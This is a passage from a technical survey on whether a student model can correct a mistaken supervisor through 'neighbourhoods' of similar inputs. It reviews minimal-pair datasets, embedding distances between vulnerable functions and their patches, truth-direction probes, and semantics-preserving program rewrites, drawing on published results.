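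Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the common functions resemble the models' training data and the altered ones do not. If so, faulty near-copies are rare for familiar code but not for unfamiliar code, which has no well-known version to outnumber them. Preference is only a rough guide to frequency, though, and a procedure, not programmers' mistakes, produced the altered programs here.

Changes that reverse a verdict occur naturally in factual text. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected over 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed an underlying fact. This is evidence that such changes are numerous, but not that they make up a large share of all text.

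Neither study measures how often a single edit would flip the label of a model's own output, which is what matters if the student is to judge programs and claims that models write. This frequency probably varies with task difficulty. If a model gets a task right half the time, its correct and incorrect answers are equally common, but they aren't necessarily close together.

### Datasets made of minimal pairs

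Researchers have built test sets from minimal pairs for years, originally to expose models that scored well by using shortcuts. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, some of them paraphrases and some not. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different routes. The best models of the time, trained on existing data, had an accuracy below 40%, which is worse than chance. Adding PAWS examples to their training raised their accuracy to 85%. Models that could not relate distant words failed even with the extra training.

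*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) generalizes the approach. A contrast set is a sample of inputs within a small distance of a chosen example, each with its true label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. This consistency is close to the opposite of the stability that the neighbourhood theories require. A student that always gives neighbouring inputs the same label fails every contrast set that contains two labels, however accurate it is elsewhere.

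Schuster and colleagues built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia revisions and some synthetic ones. It has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs. A claim comes with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supports it. Training on these pairs improved accuracy by 10% on deliberately difficult fact-checking examples and by 6% on difficult entailment examples.

Much larger models still have this problem. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered the numbers in real claims that were paired with evidence. In one example, the evidence gives a US unemployment rate of 3.5%, and the altered claim puts it at "six percent". The table shows how often each model accepted the original true claims and rejected the altered ones.

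| Model | Original true claims | Altered, now false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no extra training | 78.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims only | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original and altered claims | 93.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro is better than its average score suggests, because the average includes claims in which "#" marks replace the number. Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false, which is debatable, and GPT-5.4 Pro rejects only 17% of them. It rejects between 86% and 93% of claims when the number is replaced with a different number, a different range or a wrong approximation.

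In the third row, training on correctly labelled data with no altered claims improved the small model's performance on the original true claims but almost eliminated its ability to detect a changed number. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is too big for that to matter much. The model presumably learned to rely on something in the claim or the evidence that predicts the verdict in ordinary data and stays the same when the number changes.

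The last row shows that training on altered claims with correct labels avoids the damage, but a student may not have such labels. They were available here because each altered claim was made by changing a number in a claim known to be true, which makes it false. A supervisor who overlooks the changed number would label the altered claim true, and training on that label would teach the student to ignore the number.

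### Too sensitive or too invariant

A model is over-sensitive if a harmless change to an example, such as renaming a variable, alters its answer, and over-invariant if its answer stays the same after a change that alters the correct label, such as a different loop bound. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that fixing over-sensitivity can cause over-invariance.

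One study used handwritten digits to test models trained to keep the same answer under any small change to the pixels. Such a change can alter the correct label, and in one example changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. When people read 100 images altered this way, at least 70% of the readers agreed on a new digit for 55 of the images. On images that readers saw as a new digit, an ordinary model agreed with them 80% of the time, while the models trained to resist small changes agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

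One of the tested models was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change below a certain size. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that size, its labels matched those of human readers only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that changes of that size never alter the true label. A student trained to be consistent over too wide a neighbourhood would have the same flaw.

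Standard tests don't reveal over-invariance because ordinary datasets contain few near misses. Tramèr and colleagues argue that cleaning up data also makes incidental features more predictive of the label, so a model can rely on them, ignore the decisive detail and still score well. The number-blind Qwen model fits this description. Training on rotated and shifted digits, which keep their labels, brought the models closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

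In code, over-invariance appears as what Yang and colleagues call reversion, where a model reads an altered program but predicts the output of the original. On the common list functions, two DeepSeek-Coder models from late 2023 did this more than half the time. GPT-4o did it 16% of the time, and three reasoning models released in early 2025 did it at most 3% of the time. So a capable student can respond to a single changed operator, at least in short programs with a specific input to trace. This sensitivity is desirable in a code reviewer, but it also means that the student is not stable on any neighbourhood that links a program to its altered version, so a guarantee based on that neighbourhood doesn't apply to it.

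Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure which always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would put harmless changes close by and decisive changes far away, so anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. The neighbourhood theories need only a fairly small set of neighbours that mostly share a label, so the result doesn't rule out a useful neighbourhood. But it does suggest that a simple measure, such as the number of changed characters, won't produce one.

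Hahn and colleagues conjecture that large models learn the highly sensitive computations during pretraining, so that a simple classifier on top of their vectors is enough for a new task. If that holds for code, two functions that differ by one character could lie far apart in a model's representation, and two that look quite different could lie close together.

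## Does distance in a model's representation separate right from wrong?

If a pretrained model gives an input x the vector h(x), also called an embedding, the representation ball of radius r around x is

N(x) = { x′ : ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ r }.

The relation is symmetric, as the theory requires, and nobody has to write paraphrases or rewrite programs to use it.

### What the radius has to satisfy

Let δ be the distance between a faulty function and its repaired version. Let ρ be the distance from a program the supervisor mislabels to the nearest program that has the same true label and that the supervisor labels correctly. The ball can only help if

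ρ ≤ r < δ.

If r is δ or more, the ball contains both members of a minimal pair, so it doesn't preserve the true label. If r is less than ρ, the mislabelled program has no neighbour that could correct it. The average-case theory of Lang and colleagues allows some exceptions, but it also requires the correcting neighbours to make up a reasonable share of the ball, so one program at distance ρ is only the minimum.

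Stability is easy to get with a simple enough student. A linear classifier on fixed vectors has a flat boundary, so it gives every input in a ball of radius r the same label whenever the ball's centre is more than r from that boundary. If r is small, the classifier is therefore robust at most examples. But if the distance δ between a faulty function and its repair is tiny, the classifier can label them differently only when the boundary passes between them.

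Most studies of code report cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so a cosine near 1 means a short distance.

### How far a security fix moves a function

Security fixes are a good source of natural minimal pairs, because developers keep both the vulnerable function and the patched one. The edits are usually small. Ni, Zhao and colleagues found that 52.6% of 10,900 vulnerable C and C++ functions could be fixed by changing at most five lines (*Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning*, 2023).

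In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) measured how far such fixes move a function's vector. They used five code models to compute vectors for 3,789 pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. The last column gives the median cosine as an angle.

| Model | Mean cosine | Median cosine | Median angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.9998 | 1.1° |
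| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.9995 | 1.8° |
| CodeT5-770m | 0.9867 | 0.9979 | 3.7° |
| CodeT5-base | 0.9834 | 0.9978 | 3.8° |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.9929 | 6.8° |

CodeBERT's vectors are about 18 units long, and half of the fixes to vulnerable functions move the vector by 0.34 units or less. A ball centred on a vulnerable function's vector therefore needs a radius below 0.34 to exclude the repaired version in even half of the cases.

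Whether these distances are short depends on how far apart other functions lie, and cosines between code vectors are generally high. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) randomly paired competition programs that had passed their tests. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama, depending on the layer, 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder. The vectors share a strong common direction, so even unrelated programs have similar vectors.

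UniXcoder's mean cosine of 0.977 is therefore weak evidence of closeness on its own, because it falls within StarEncoder's range for random pairs. CodeBERT's 0.9988 is above every figure for random pairs. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a vulnerable function usually lies closer to its own repair than to an unrelated function with the same label. Some of the distance between functions is also unrelated to what they do. Diera and colleagues found that similarity between programming languages falls as the difference in program length grows.

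Even a renamed copy can be far from the original program. *GraphCode2Vec* (2021) reports a pair with a cosine of only 0.61 in CodeBERT and 0.70 in GraphCodeBERT, or angles of about 52° and 46°. This is one example, and the vectors may have been computed differently from those of Farhad and Dass. Still, the renamed program is farther away than the patched one, which is the wrong order for a representation ball because only the renamed program deserves the same label.

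These figures don't prove that ρ is larger than δ, because ρ depends on the nearest suitable program, and a big enough collection may contain a very close one. But the closest programs with the same label are likely to be copies with trivial changes, which the reviewer probably mislabels too.

(Farhad and Dass use the closeness for a different purpose, as a warning that a patch may have left other problems behind. Static analysers, which are programs that look for suspicious code without running it, flagged about 61% of the patched functions they ranked as riskiest. Such tools raise false alarms, but some of these functions may not deserve the label "safe".)

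Newer embedding models have the same weakness. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) wrote descriptions of 939 Python tasks and paired nearly all of them with one correct solution and four buggy copies, each differing from it by a single edit. They ranked the programs by how close their vectors were to the description's. With Gemini Embedding 2, the best of the models they tested, at least one buggy copy was closer than the correct program in 66.8% of tasks. The figure was 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and would be 80% with random ordering.

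Gemini Embedding 2 always placed a working program among the ten closest to the description, so it identified the topic almost perfectly, but it placed one first only 33.1% of the time. Wrong comparison operators, such as "less than" for "less than or equal", caused the most ranking mistakes. The experiment measures distance from a description to code, not between programs, but this is still relevant because a function is only correct or faulty relative to what it is supposed to do.

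### Do models give both versions the same verdict?

A model's verdict need not follow the distance between vectors, because later computation can amplify a small difference. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested this with 68 language models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Each model judged the vulnerable and patched versions separately, three times each, and the majority verdict counted.

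A pair can come out in four ways. The model can flag only the vulnerable version, which is correct, or only the patched one, which is the reverse. It can also flag both or clear both. To interpret the results, Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with a null model that flags any function with a fixed probability p, whatever the code contains. The null model produces

both flagged = p²

both cleared = (1 − p)²

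correct = reversed = p(1 − p).

The net score is the proportion of correct pairs minus the proportion of reversed pairs, and it is always zero for the null model. The subtraction matters because a coin flip gets 25% of pairs right, a higher proportion than 65 of the 68 models achieved, but also reverses 25%. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
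|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 flags 63% of all functions. If it judged the two versions in each pair independently, it would flag both in about 40% of pairs and clear both in about 14%, but the actual figures are 53% and 27%. The code that the two versions share strongly influences the verdict, and in most pairs the patch doesn't change it. When the patch does change the verdict, Opus gets 177 pairs right and 19 reversed.

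64 of the 68 models gave both versions the same answer more often than would be expected if their answers were independent. Three of the other four flag nearly everything, so the test could not detect dependence between their answers. The net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 models, positive for 30 (between 3% and 22%), and negative for one.

Earlier models showed the same pattern. *To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 of them on 386 vulnerable functions and their fixes. On average, the models failed to distinguish 69.7% of the pairs, got 16.3% right and reversed 14.0%, so right answers exceeded reversed ones by only 2.3 percentage points. The models often misread the code that made a function safe. Half of the explanations that discussed a bounds check or a null-pointer check got it wrong.

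Most of these models are therefore over-invariant in the sense of the previous section, and stability of this kind offers no route to correction.

One reasonable objection to these tests is that a function often depends on code elsewhere in the program, and without that code even an expert may be unable to say whether the function is safe. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that is safe only because a helper function stops the program when it runs out of memory. Without the helper's code, GPT-4o classified the patched function as vulnerable, based on how such helpers more commonly behave.

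Li and colleagues supplied related functions and type declarations for 2,000 pairs, and the best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. They also used a second model to check explanations against the known vulnerability, so their scores are not directly comparable with Cichoń and Dmitruk's. They attribute only about 9.5% of false alarms to the model missing the patch. More often, the model identified the patch but wrongly classified it as incomplete.

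Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that some of their pairs can't be decided from the function alone. They also mention a system of several cooperating models that first writes down what the code should do. It gets 64% of PrimeVul pairs right, far more than any single model given only the function. Missing context explains part of the failure. It also limits the representation ball, because a vector computed from the function alone can't reflect facts outside it.

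### A direction can carry what distance hides

Two functions can be very close together and still easy to tell apart. For example, a model might represent each function as a vector with two coordinates. The first ranges from −10 to 10 and represents the function's purpose. The second is −0.1 if the function is vulnerable and +0.1 if it is safe. A function and its repair are only 0.2 apart, while two vulnerable functions with different purposes may be many units apart. Any radius large enough to link such functions also links each one to its repair, yet a rule that uses only the second coordinate always distinguishes vulnerable functions from safe ones.

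A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on true labels, that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the activations of models they had tested, and evaluated each probe on software projects that were not in its training data. They measured only how often the probe scored the vulnerable version of a function higher than the patched version, so chance is 50%. This is easier than judging each function separately, because it doesn't require one threshold that works for all functions.

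For six models examined closely, the probe ranked 81% or 82% of pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts ranked between 50% and 57% correctly, counting ties as coin flips. Asking the models for a yes or no and comparing the probabilities of the two answers did no better than the written verdicts.

The 82% overstates what the probe had learned, because patches usually add code. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling the shorter function vulnerable would beat the probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also looked at 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. The median probe across 67 models still ranked 78% of these correctly. A tf-idf baseline, which counts the words and symbols in the code and gives more weight to rare ones, ranked 64% correctly. The activations evidently contain information about the patch beyond length and word counts.

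On the 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the median probe got 55%, close to chance. A probe that recognized vulnerability in general should do better when the fix is a deletion. This one seems to have learned signs of added code, such as safety checks, which only correlate with safety. The probe also had true labels, and the researchers did not test whether the models use this information when they reach a verdict.

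The vectors partly encode the detail that separates right from wrong, at least for one common kind of fix. But plain distance gives that detail too little weight, and the models' own verdicts mostly don't reflect it.

### Training the distance

Training can strengthen a useful direction that is too weak. Contrastive learning trains a model to move the representations of chosen pairs of inputs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) applies this to vulnerable functions and their patches in the Linux kernel, starting from CodeBERT.

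PatchCon pulls together pairs of vulnerable functions and pairs of safe functions. It pushes apart random pairs with different labels and, with twice the weight, each vulnerable function and its own patch. For a pair that should be apart, the penalty is

weight × ln(1 + exp((cosine − m) / τ)),

where m is a margin and τ controls how steeply the penalty rises once the cosine exceeds it. In effect, the training tries to increase δ while reducing the distance between functions with the same label. The model also learns to classify each function separately, and this classification supplies the verdicts.

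The table compares PatchCon with ordinary CodeBERT and two other contrastive methods that Lu and colleagues trained on the same data. ContraBERT's contrastive training uses altered copies of code and text, without vulnerability labels. DELTA uses vulnerable and patched pairs but gives them no extra weight. The main test has 432 pairs. The last column covers 111 pairs from vulnerabilities published more than a year after the newest one in the training data. The net scores are calculated from the published results.

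| Method | Correct | Reversed | Net score | Net score, newer vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| ContraBERT | 6.7% | 3.7% | 3.0% | −1.8% |
| DELTA | 20.6% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 12.0% | 20.6% | 5.4% |

On the main test, PatchCon gets more than six times as many pairs right as CodeBERT. When Lu and colleagues removed the patched pairs from training, the share of correct pairs fell from 32.6% to 7.2%. In one success, a patch adds a condition to check whether a data structure is already "dead", and the model's vulnerability score drops from 0.74 to 0.26. In one failure, a patch adds a missing check after a memory allocation, but the score stays at 0.998 or higher.

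One vulnerability can affect several functions, so some of the gain comes from vulnerabilities that also appear in training. On pairs from vulnerabilities absent from training and validation, PatchCon gets 24.0% right. On the 111 pairs from the newer vulnerabilities, it gets 18 right (16.2%), which Lu and colleagues report as the best result of the methods they compared. But it also reverses 12, and the difference between 18 and 12 is too small to distinguish from chance. DELTA gets 14 right and reverses two, so PatchCon no longer leads by net score, though 111 pairs and one training run per method are too few to settle which is better.

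The larger difficulty is that PatchCon needs accurate labels for which functions are vulnerable. The reviewer who overlooks off-by-one errors would label both a faulty function and its repaired version as safe. Training may then pair the two and pull their representations together, when they need to be farther apart.

Ni and colleagues use contrastive training without such labels, pulling together different encodings of the same function and pushing them away from other functions. But this also pushes safe functions away from each other, because the procedure doesn't identify which differences matter. ContraBERT's results are barely distinguishable from CodeBERT's, which suggests that general contrastive training doesn't solve the problem on its own.

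Version histories can provide labels that correct some of the original reviewer's mistakes, because a later fix can reveal a bug the reviewer missed. This works only for bugs that somebody eventually found. A distance learned from known kinds of bug would help with the rest only if it carried over to unknown kinds, and none of PatchCon's tests withholds a whole kind of bug from training. The weak results on newer vulnerabilities give some reason to doubt that it would carry over.

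### Truth directions

"The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1989" have the same topic and share almost all their words. If their vectors mainly reflect topic, they will be close together, just as code models place a function next to its patch. For simple factual claims, however, researchers have had more success finding a direction that separates true from false.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) studied the activations of Llama 2 models on simple factual statements, such as where cities are located and what Spanish words mean. The activations for true and false statements separated along a line, and a probe trained on one topic often worked on another. Moving the activations along this line could also make the model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for vulnerabilities, because Cichoń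 and Dmitruk did not try the corresponding intervention with their probes.

Negation complicates the picture. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on affirmative statements and found that they generalized poorly to negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. In their account, the activation for a statement is approximately

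h = μ + t·g + t·s·q,

where μ depends on the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. Leaving out μ, four claims about the Berlin Wall come out as follows.

| Claim | True? | Position |
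|---|---|---|
| It fell in 1989 | yes | g + q |
| It did not fall in 1989 | no | −g + q |
| It fell in 1988 | no | −g − q |
| It did not fall in 1988 | yes | g − q |

Negating a claim flips the signs of both t and s, so their product stays the same and the claim moves only along g, by twice the length of g. The two true claims in the table differ only along q, so they are twice the length of q apart. If q is longer than g, "It fell in 1989" is closer to its own false negation than to the true claim "It did not fall in 1988", and any ball centred on "It fell in 1989" that includes the other true claim also includes the false negation.

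The same formula explains why the probes failed. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction g + q, along which true and false affirmative statements differ. If g and q are perpendicular, its score for a true negated statement is the squared length of g minus the squared length of q. When the two are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. When q is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements allows a probe to find g alone.

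Measuring distance only along g would remove the influence of topic and wording and make claims with the same truth value neighbours. These neighbourhoods would add little, because anyone who has found g can already classify a claim by checking which side of a threshold it falls on. Tramèr and colleagues proved a similar point about perfect distance measures.

Finding g still requires labels, but the supervisor may be better able to provide them here than the code reviewer. A rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains can still correctly label thousands of statements about cities and dates. If the direction learned from those statements carries over to topics the rater gets wrong, and the student represents the brain claim as false, the student could correct the rater. The direction must also remain stable when someone rewords a claim. Contrast-consistent search, which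 a later section examines, tries to find a truth direction without labels by using the relation between a claim and its negation.

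## Which changes to a program leave its correctness unchanged?

A program is correct or faulty only relative to a specification, which fixes the acceptable outputs for every permitted input. A search function, for example, might have to return a position of a given number in any sorted list, or −1 if the number isn't there. The label therefore belongs to a program P and a specification S together:

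P is correct for S if, for every input x that S permits, S accepts the output P(x).

If a rewrite P′ gives the same output as P on every permitted input, then P′ meets this definition exactly when P does, whatever S requires. The rewrite therefore preserves the label by definition, whereas being within some radius of P in a model's representation does not guarantee this, whatever the radius.

Programs can share a correctness label without behaving alike. For example, if 7 occurs twice in a list, two correct search functions may return different positions for it.

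A rewrite that leaves a program's outputs unchanged can still make it slower, harder to read or less secure. For example, an optimizer may delete the line that erases a password from memory, because the program never reads that memory again. An attacker who gets access to the memory can then find the password. If the specification includes a time limit or a rule about secrets, two programs with equal outputs can have different correctness labels.

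*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can recognize equivalent programs, and it defines equivalent behaviour differently for each kind of program. C programs must have the same internal state at corresponding points. Programs for graphics processors need only produce the same mathematical result, ignoring rounding. Assembly programs need only match in certain output registers.

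Whether a program is correct also depends on which inputs are permitted. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, give the example of a Java function that adds 2 to a number t times. Its specification covers only inputs for which the result fits into a Java integer. Without that restriction, the same code would be incorrect.

### The conditions on common rewrites

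Each standard rewrite preserves a program's correctness only under some condition. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses renaming, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, loop conversion and loop unrolling. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) gives formal rules for copy propagation and constant folding, which compilers use to simplify code.

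| Rewrite | Example | Safe if |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` becomes `t` | nothing else in reach has the new name, and every use changes |
| Mirroring a comparison | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | the order of evaluating the two sides makes no difference |
| Swapping branches | the two blocks of an if-else trade places | the new condition is the exact negation of the old one |
| Reordering statements | `x = 1; y = 2` becomes `y = 2; x = 1` | neither statement changes anything the other uses, prints anything or can fail |
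| Loop conversion | `for n in nums` becomes a `while` loop with a counter | `nums` has numbered positions, and the counter advances on every pass |
| Loop unrolling | a copy of the last pass moves to after the loop | the loop cannot end early |
| Adding or removing dead code | `if False: x = 1` | the code can never run, or nothing uses its result |
| Copy propagation | after `x = y`, `y` replaces `x` | neither variable has changed since |
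| Constant folding | `2 * 3 - 1` becomes `5` | the running program would compute the same value |

These conditions are easy to overlook. Python has a built-in function called `sum`, so renaming `total` to `sum` breaks any function that also calls the built-in. When a `for` loop is converted to a `while` loop, a `continue` statement can skip the line that advances the counter, so that the loop never ends.

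Recognising dead code can require analysis. In one EquiBench example, a C program sets a variable to 1 only if two pointers are equal. The pointers refer to separate pieces of memory, so they can never be equal and the assignment never runs. Removing the assignment is safe, but a reader has to work out what both pointers refer to before they can know this.

For copy propagation, Laneve and colleagues note which variables must hold the same value at each instruction. They update these notes until nothing changes, then simplify the code. In a factorial program, `tmp = n - 1` followed by `n = tmp` becomes `n = n - 1`. Such reasoning is easy to get wrong in Python. If `a` is a list, `b = a` gives it a second name without copying it, so after `a += [1]` both names still refer to the same, longer list. If `a` is a number, `b` keeps the old value after `a += 1`, and replacing `b` with `a` would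 be a mistake.

Published transformations that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour do not always do so. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found 94 supposedly safe transformations in 28 publications. Its researchers had access to 39 of them but could use only 16, because the others had errors in unusual cases or did not fit the programming language or the setting. They call for a shared collection of transformations with proofs of correctness.

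### A bug that survives rewriting

The following Java function searches a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range in which the number can lie.

```java
int search(int[] a, int key) {
    int lo = 0, hi = a.length - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
        else hi = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
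}
```

Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and sums beyond that wrap round to negative numbers. If `lo` is 1.5 billion and `hi` is 2 billion, the midpoint should be 1.75 billion. But the sum, 3.5 billion, is too large and becomes −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a position in the array, so the program crashes. This overflow can occur only in arrays with more than about 1.07 billion elements, and reviewers or ordinary tests can easily miss it.

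The safe rewrites preserve the bug. The program still computes the same sum if we rename `lo` and `hi` to `left` and `right`, turn the `while` loop into `for (; lo <= hi; )`, store the sum in a new variable before halving it, or add a line that never runs. Any combination of these rewrites produces a program that crashes on the same arrays.

Replacing the midpoint formula `(lo + hi) / 2` with `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` doesn't change its value in ordinary arithmetic, and because `lo` is a whole number, the results also match after rounding down. A Python programmer can use either formula, because Python's integers have no upper limit. In Java, `lo + hi` can overflow, but the new formula doesn't, because `hi - lo` is never larger than `hi`. This algebraic rewrite therefore fixes the bug and changes the label from faulty to correct.

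Whether the label changes also depends on the specification. If the specification permits only arrays of up to a billion elements, both versions are correct, so the rewrite doesn't change the label.

If we add the midpoint rule to a list of safe Java rewrites, the faulty function becomes a neighbour of its repaired version. A reviewer who misses the overflow approves both, though only the repaired version is correct. A student that treats neighbours alike would then be more likely to call the faulty version correct. The damage depends on how many programs the rule affects. The guarantee of Wei and colleagues can tolerate a rule that flips the label of one program in a thousand, but a flawed renaming rule could affect nearly every program.

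The safe midpoint formula is also common. Yang and colleagues show a Python binary search, written by a language model, that uses the formula even though Python doesn't need it. For a function this familiar, the neighbour with the opposite label is probably not rare.

### Why the rewrites have to come from a list

Linking every pair of equivalent programs would be simpler, but no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. For any program Q with its input fixed, we can define two functions. The first, f(n), runs Q for n steps and returns 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 otherwise. The second, g(n), always returns 0. These functions are equivalent exactly when Q never finishes. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

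A fixed list of rewrites avoids the problem because nobody has to compare two arbitrary programs. A single proof that a rule is safe under its condition covers every program to which the rule applies. Applying the rules then produces the neighbours. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) cites undecidability as a reason why it is difficult to collect equivalent programs from GitHub, and generates them with compiler transformations instead.

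Checking a rule's condition can be undecidable too, since no procedure can always determine whether a piece of code will ever run. Compilers therefore apply a rewrite only when they can establish that its condition holds. This produces fewer neighbours, but none of them are mislabelled.

Another advantage of proved rewrites over small edits is that they can be chained safely. If P behaves like P′ and P′ behaves like P″, then P behaves like P″, so a chain of a thousand proved rewrites is as reliable as a single one. Small edits lack this guarantee, because two that each look harmless can together introduce a bug. The theory also requires the relation to be symmetric, and allowing each rule to run backwards is enough to make it so.

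No list of checkable rules can connect every pair of equivalent programs. If one could, we could run Q while searching through the rewrites of f for one that produces g. Either Q would finish, or the search would eventually reach g, which would mean that Q never finishes. We could therefore always find out whether Q finishes, which Turing's result rules out.

EquiBench includes a pair of programs that compute Fibonacci numbers, one with recursion and the other with a loop, and none of the rewrites in the table turns one into the other. For short assembly programs, a tool called a superoptimizer can search for other versions and prove each one equivalent. In one case, a single processor instruction replaced a loop that counts the ones in a binary number. But the assembly programs in EquiBench have at most 29 lines, and such proofs become much harder for longer programs.

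Many experiments rely on tests instead of proofs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska count a rewrite as semantics-preserving if the new program passes the same tests as the old one. Both midpoint formulas would pass any test that uses an array of ordinary size.

### Do models give rewritten programs the same answer?

A neighbourhood of proved rewrites preserves every label, but the student's predictions must also be stable across it. Most of the evidence concerns a related task, predicting a program's output for a given input. Safe rewrites don't change the correct output, so a model that understands the program should not change its prediction.

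Two studies tested recent models on this task using CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) renamed variables and, separately, applied a group of changes that included loop conversion, dead code and swapped operands. In the 2026 revision of their study, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested each kind of rewrite on its own. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

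| Version of the code | GPT-5.2, Spiess and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, Spiess and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | Gemini 3, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 99.2 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Renamed variables | 75.8 | 98.4 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Group of syntax changes | 76.4 | 95.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Loop conversion | not tested | not tested | 42.2 | 29.1 |
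| Loop unrolling | not tested | not tested | 23.0 | 24.4 |

The results differ sharply, even for the original programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that unrolling lowers Gemini 3's score on a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, from 100% to 29.6%. They conclude that even the best models depend heavily on the surface form of code.

Their figures suggest that the largest falls come from how the programs were scored. After unrolling, each of the nine models they tested keeps between 24% and 33% of its original score on LiveCodeBench, and between 25% and 32% on CRUXEval. A small Llama model and GPT-5.2 are unlikely to be equally fragile, but we would expect this pattern if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the procedure could unroll and the others counted as failures. In that case, unrolling itself would do little harm.

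This doesn't explain everything. After loop conversion, GPT-5.2 is right on 72% of the LiveCodeBench programs, so at least that many must have been suitable for conversion. Gemini 3 is right on only 55%. Renaming applies to almost any program and slightly raises GPT-5.2's score, but lowers Gemini 3's from 100% to 68%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings as new names. In one example, they changed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, and two smaller models that had reached the right answer before the change failed even after five rounds of feedback. Spiess and colleagues took their names from popular Python projects, which may be why the new names barely affected Gemini 3 Pro.

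The fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy in the study by Spiess and colleagues is also hard to attribute to rewriting. When they changed only the inputs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 80%. When they instead added only instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, it fell to 76%. Rewriting the programs therefore had about the same effect as either of these changes. GPT-5.2 may have memorized answers to the original questions, in which case its normal accuracy in this set-up is a little under 80% and rewriting barely lowers it. Under the new prompt, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted errors for about 4% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, but Spiess and colleagues could not explain the rest of the fall.

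Gemini 3 Pro's result in that study is the most encouraging for the neighbourhood theory, because the model loses only 3.5 points under the syntax changes and less than one point under renaming. But even if verdicts on correctness changed for only 3.5% of rewrites, up to 35% of programs could be non-robust at a tolerance of 10%. Verdicts may be more stable than predicted outputs, because they have only two possible values.

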